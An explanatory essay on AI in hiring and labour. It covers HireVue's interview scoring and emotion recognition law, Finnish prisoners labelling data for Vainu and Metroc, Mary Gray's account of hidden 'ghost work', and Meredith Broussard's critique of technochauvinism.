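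HireVue did not respond to Chen and Hao's request for comment, but elsewhere it defended automated scoring as a way to reduce the bias of human interviewers. That bias is a real problem, and any fair comparison has to include it. A spokesperson also told The Sociable that the company agreed with Barrett's observations. That position is consistent if the software only looked for links between movements and performance. It is harder to reconcile with HireVue's marketing, where the company listed "emotions" among the data it collected and promised to reveal candidates' "emotional intelligence".

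### What HireVue scores now

HireVue decided in January 2021 to drop facial analysis. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, later said it had added little value compared with the controversy it caused, Fortune (2021) reported. The company told SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". If so, facial expressions had counted for up to 30 percent of some applicants' scores while adding little value, at least by the end.

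HireVue kept vocal tone as a criterion at that time, according to *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion*. But in a 2026 guide for customers, HireVue says its AI-scored interviews use only a transcript of the candidate's words, and that none of its products analyses facial expressions or emotions. A language model looks for evidence of 19 competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving, and a second program turns the results into scores.

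The guide reports an average correlation of 0.69 between those scores and the ratings of human experts, across 99,411 interview responses. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. Squaring 0.69 gives about 0.48, so the software's scores account for a little under half of the variation in the experts' ratings. This is substantial agreement about interview answers, but it does not show how well the people with high scores went on to do their jobs.

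Scoring only a candidate's words also doesn't remove every effect of how they speak. HireVue says accent plays no part because the scoring program receives only text. But a transcription program produces that text, and although HireVue puts its average error rate in English below 10 percent, the rate could be much higher for some accents. Word choice and answer length can also differ between groups. An outside audit of HireVue's tools recommended changing the weight given to very short answers, which minority candidates were more likely to give.

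HireVue says it tests its scoring models for such differences before releasing them. One test is the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. If half of white applicants pass, at least 40 percent of Black applicants should. Applicants can refuse AI scoring and have a recruiter assess their answers instead. This improves on the arrangement EPIC complained about, though applicants may worry that refusing will look bad.

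Voice analysis has returned in a different product, AI Interviewer, a voice-based system that Hirevue (2026) launched in June 2026. According to the company's guide, its English test evaluates fluency and pronunciation. Both are relevant to some jobs, and measuring them is much less speculative than inferring personality, but the measurements still need independent testing. DeepLearning.AI's *Tech & Society* page recounts an earlier test of two other companies' interview tools, MyInterview and Curious Thing, in which a candidate who spoke only German got high marks for English.

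### Emotion recognition at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants, so an employer in the EU could not lawfully use software to judge an applicant's feelings from their face or voice. The ban doesn't cover software that analyses only a transcript, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. HireVue accepts that its scored interviews are "high-risk" under the Act's separate rules for hiring.

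The workplace ban protects workers but not the customers they deal with. The University of Michigan School of Information cites CallFinder, which analyses the emotions of both customers and agents during calls. A European call centre could not use it to monitor its agents' moods, but the ban would not stop it from analysing its customers. It is less clear whether the ban covers a prediction like Voicesense's that an employee will quit, since the company could say it is forecasting behaviour and not inferring a feeling.

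EPIC supports the ban. In comments to the Dutch data protection authority, it criticised the scientific basis of emotion recognition and its bias across cultures. Better science would answer those two complaints, but EPIC also objected that the technology lets employers and schools control the details of people's behaviour.

The US has no equivalent federal ban. Illinois's law on AI video interviews, which took effect in January 2020, was the first in the country to require employers to be transparent and obtain consent, according to Bloomberg Law. Hinkle (2021), in *The Modern Lie Detector*, looked to an older federal law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which stops most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants. That law covers voice stress analysers, and an applicant's consent does not exempt the employer from the ban. But it applies to devices that assess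 honesty, so an employer could argue that it does not cover a score for enthusiasm or confidence.

American employers still use the technology. In 2025, Noura Howell, a researcher at Georgia Tech, said emotion AI had quietly shaped decisions in hiring, education, mental health and public safety despite its inaccuracy and bias. The public views emotion AI much less favourably than it viewed police facial recognition in the Pew survey Chen covered. Partnership on AI cites US and British surveys in which almost all respondents found at least some existing uses of mood detection in advertising and hiring unacceptable.

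## Data labellers and doubts about claims for AI

Much of the software in Chen's articles learned from examples that people had sorted and tagged. She wrote about data labellers twice in the spring of 2019. The first article appeared two weeks after her feature on voice analysis.

### Finnish prisoners and Vainu

In *Inmates in Finland are training AI as part of prison labor*, Chen (2019) reported that Vainu, a Finnish startup, was building a database of companies that businesses could use to find contractors. It had collected hundreds of thousands of business articles from the internet and needed people to label them, for instance by deciding whether an article that mentioned Apple was about the technology company or a fruit business.

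Vainu had articles in English labelled through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay people small sums for short tasks. The site was of little use for Finnish, and the company had only one trainee labelling Finnish text. Vainu's offices were in the same building as the headquarters of the Criminal Sanctions Agency, which ran Finland's prisons, and the founders thought of having prisoners do the work.

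About five million people speak Finnish, but Vainu lacked Finnish speakers who would work at Mechanical Turk rates. It paid the agency for each completed task, at roughly the rate it would have paid on the site. The agency chose the prisoners and decided how much of the money they received.

Vainu sent ten computers to two prisons, in Helsinki and Turku. Tuomas Rasila, a co-founder, estimated that a little under 100 prisoners were doing the work for a few hours a day. That seems too many for ten computers, since 100 people working three hours each would need every machine for 30 hours a day. Satu Rahkila, a specialist at the agency, presented slides titled *Prisoners involved in the development of artificial intelligence* at a conference that May. Rahkila (2019) described one prisoner using a computer in the morning and another in the afternoon, which would make about 20 people a day. Rasila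 may have been counting everyone who took a turn.

### Was it training?

Rasila said one selling point of the scheme was the growing global demand for training AI. A public relations representative pitched the work to The Verge as a job that could "empower" inmates. But Rasila told Chen that the tasks had "zero learning curve" and required only literacy. If anyone who can read can do the job immediately, having done it is unlikely to impress an employer.

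The agency's better argument was that the work suited prisons. Rahkila saw the short training time as an advantage because prisoners serving short sentences could start quickly. The work was also open to people the prison could not place in a workshop, and it took more thought than packing screws. In one exercise, prisoners had to mark "the city of Helsinki" as an organisation when it was hiring summer workers and as a location when the text meant the place.

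Rahkila also said the work taught digital skills, which prisoners would need because so many services had moved online. Security rules limited this benefit, as each computer ran only Vainu's application and had no open internet access. Prisoners could get used to a screen and keyboard but could not practise applying for a job or filling in an official form.

Sarah T. Roberts, who studies information workers at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Chen that such jobs tend to be "rote, menial, and repetitive". She said an ethics board would not approve a similar partnership with prisoners if a university researcher proposed it. She also objected to the pay. Vainu matched the rate on Mechanical Turk, where one study had found that workers earned a median of $2 an hour. The prisoners may have received even less, because Vainu paid the agency and not them.

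Lilly Irani, a communication professor at the University of California, San Diego, did not think AI made the story special. Americans have long argued over whether prison labour exploits inmates or helps rehabilitate them. Irani was more surprised by the publicity than by the work. She thought the hype around AI let its promoters "masquerade really old forms of labor exploitation" as prison reform.

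Irani was right that the arrangement was old. Finnish prisoners generally have to work or take vocational training, so labelling was one more prison job. It is harder to judge from a comparison with the US whether the work was exploitative. About a third of Finland's prisons are open, with inmates living and working much like other citizens, and John Pratt, who studies penal systems, told Chen that the country puts less emphasis on security than the US does. However, Vainu's pilot was in closed prisons.

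### Metroc's programme

The agency, now called the Prison and Probation Service of Finland, signed a similar agreement in April 2022 with Metroc, which sells data on construction projects. The agency's *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons* describes a one-year pilot with 12 workstations in four prisons. Prisoners read documents and answer questions such as whether a text contains an approved building permit. Metroc first teaches them the basics of the construction industry, so they learn somewhat more than prisoners did from Vainu's tasks.

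A year later, the Prison and Probation Service of Finland said in *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence* that everyone involved was satisfied. Some prisoners had gone on to take a basic course on AI, and 11 women had taken part at Hämeenlinna Prison. These signs are encouraging, but the announcement gave no figures on employment or reoffending after release, which would be needed to judge rehabilitation.

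Prisoners get the standard allowance for prison work. In *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers*, Min reports that one of them, who used the nickname Robin, said he or she earned €3 a day at first and €4.62 later. A session usually lasts three hours, so the later figure comes to €1.54 an hour, which is also the rate given in McMaster University's *Long hours and low wages*. Pia Puolakka, a project manager at the prison service, called the pay fair because prisoners don't pay for food or housing. That justifies paying prisoners less than other workers, but it does not show why a private company should benefit from the difference.

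Robin called the work boring but said it had given some rhythm to everyday life and that Robin had learned from it what AI was. Puolakka translated and forwarded these answers, so they are weak evidence of what prisoners would say if officials weren't reading.

Tuukka Lehtiniemi, a University of Helsinki researcher who studies the programme, has given the fullest defence of it. In Wired's story about the prisons, a Human Rights Watch researcher asked what would stop companies from giving inmates traumatic material to label. Lehtiniemi replied in *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?* that existing rules would, just as they stop companies from making prisoners handle toxic substances with bare hands. He argued that technology companies cannot reshape a Finnish prison to their liking, and that assuming the worst about every AI project leads people to overlook rules that work.

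Lehtiniemi's argument is a good answer to fears about what the programme might become, if someone outside the prison can check that officials follow the rules. Oğuz Alyanak, who researches labour at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Min that strict regulation can also keep problems at work out of public view. He would not comment on the Finnish case.

The programme is unlikely to grow much. Finland has only about 3,000 people in closed prisons, and Lehtiniemi said companies that need a lot of data in Finnish will have to look elsewhere. Metroc's own staff, including its founder, label data too.

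### Mary L. Gray on ghost work

Chen interviewed the anthropologist Mary L. Gray about the wider workforce on 13 May 2019. Gray, a senior researcher at Microsoft Research, had asked engineers whom they paid to label images and clean up databases. Some didn't know, and others said they would rather not find out. Gray and a colleague, Siddharth Suri, went looking for these workers and wrote the book *Ghost Work* (2019) about them. Gray uses "ghost work" to mean the hidden human labour behind technology platforms, including data labelling, transcribing, translating and checking addresses.

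Gray and Suri surveyed workers on four platforms. They found as many women as men, and many people with a college education, often the first in their families to get one. In The Verge's *How Silicon Valley’s successes are fueled by an underclass of ‘ghost workers’*, Gray said these workers lacked the connections that could lead to a full-time job.

A small core of "always on" workers, 10 to 15 percent of the total depending on the platform, completed most of the tasks. They combined enough income from different sites to match a full-time salary, and some had worked out that a comparable job would require two hours of commuting a day. A larger group of "regulars", often carers or students, could step in when someone else stopped. The rest tried one or two projects and left, usually because they had no support from other workers and found the tasks exhausting.

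A platform can therefore advertise a huge workforce while depending on relatively few people, and an average across all registered workers poorly represents those who live on this income. Official statistics are no better, Gray said, because they count jobs by profession and many ghost workers don't know what to call themselves.

Gray thought companies treated these workers badly because they expected to automate the tasks soon. She expected the tasks to change but people to still be needed, because language and style keep changing. Her examples of what would be hard for software to handle included slang, speakers who mix Spanish and English, and the silent anger in a customer's voice.

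She proposed two main remedies. The first was a clear record of everyone who contributed to a product, so that a customer could trace the labour behind it. She modelled this on the garment trade in Bangladesh, where she said requiring companies to disclose who made their clothes had made a huge difference. The second was a baseline of benefits for everyone of working age. The Council on Foreign Relations summarises the principle as benefits and legal protections for all workers, whatever their employment status.

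Gray was less clear about who should pay. She told Chen that companies should supply the baseline, then made a business case for universal health care and education as public goods. Public provision suits this workforce better, because someone who does ten minutes' work for each of 30 companies has no obvious employer to insure them. Privacy also limits traceability. Vainu never learned the prisoners' names, which protected their privacy, so a useful record would have to describe pay and conditions without necessarily identifying each person.

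### Who labels data now

After the interview, the industry grew and moved much of its work to poorer countries. McMaster University's 2023 analysis cites press reports that workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour reading disturbing text for OpenAI, and that Scale AI, a labelling company, had at least 10,000 workers in the Philippines and often paid them late. It also describes a Stanford index that rated ten AI models on transparency, including transparency about labour practices, and found that companies still had much to improve, so Gray's first remedy had made little progress.

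By 2026, some of the work required much more expertise. On 3 August, OpenTrain AI (2026), a job board for such work, advertised for someone with PhD-level knowledge of physics to judge competing answers from AI models, at $80 to $160 an hour. Another advertisement posted that day offered $7 an hour for labelling videos used to train robots. Both jobs were open to applicants worldwide.

Finns can now also apply for such work outside prison. OpenTrain AI's *Remote AI training and data labeling jobs in Finland* (2026) listed 262 roles that summer, though many were open to people anywhere and some required other languages, such as Arabic or Tagalog.

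Gray was right that people would still be doing this work and that the tasks would change. Her description of the workers fits the video labeller better than the physicist, who has the credentials for a good job elsewhere. But advertisements from one site can't show how many people do each kind of work, or what they actually earn.

They also can't show how much labelling AI does itself. Developers now use language models to label text and grade other models' answers, so the human share of the work could shrink even while the number of human workers grows. A current model can tell whether a Finnish text refers to Apple or an apple grower without needing prisoners to label it. It can also follow slang and conversations that switch between Spanish and English, so Gray was too pessimistic when she said that engineers had already automated "all of the easy things". Her example of silent anger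 has held up better, because emotion recognition is still unreliable.

In June 2026, Finland's Social Democrats endorsed proposed legislation to protect data labellers and other hidden AI workers, according to IceNews' *Finland’s Social Democrats push to protect AI’s invisible workers* (2026).

### Meredith Broussard and technochauvinism

A year before the Gray interview, on 23 May 2018, Chen published an interview with Meredith Broussard, a data journalist and software developer, under the headline "How computers misunderstand the world". Broussard's book *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) criticises what she calls technochauvinism, the belief that technology is always the right solution. She told The Verge that this belief is related to utopianism but doesn't require it. For example, an executive can choose software over people without any vision of a better world.

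Broussard's examples were mostly mundane. A summer camp that takes registrations only online excludes families without suitable computers, and even families who have them may spend longer typing in every vaccine date than posting a photocopy. She wanted camps to accept both online and paper forms. Philadelphia's schools were supposed to have a central digital system for tracking textbooks, but it failed because nobody was collecting the data. Broussard said complex systems need paid staff to maintain them, which often costs far more than anyone expects. Gray's point about labelling is similar, since in both cases the people who planned the technology overlooked the labour it needed.

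Broussard preferred "human in the loop" systems, in which a person is an integral part of the process, to autonomous ones. She favoured technology that helps people drive over self-driving cars, and community managers with good software over algorithms that moderate a social network on their own.

Some of her doubts about what computers can do are now out of date:

- **Driverless cars.** After an alarming ride in one, Broussard concluded in the book that "the cyborg future is not coming any time soon". Waymo opened a taxi service with no one at the wheel to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. Its staff can still advise a car remotely when it gets confused, so people have not left the system entirely.
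- **The limits of calculation.** Broussard said computers can do anything that people can turn into maths, but that there are many things they can't do. The first part is still true. But language models turn writing, pictures and computer code into numbers, so the rule excludes far less than it seemed to in 2018.
- **Popular answers and good ones.** She warned that software trained on huge amounts of data favours what is common over what is good, and gave racism as an example of something popular online. Developers now train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers as well as on internet text. This is a partial remedy for the problem she described, and it depends on data labellers.

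Her objections to bad forms and neglected maintenance never depended on how capable computers were, so improvements in AI don't refute them. Her preference for keeping people involved is also still reasonable, but it only helps if those people have the time and authority to reject the software's output.
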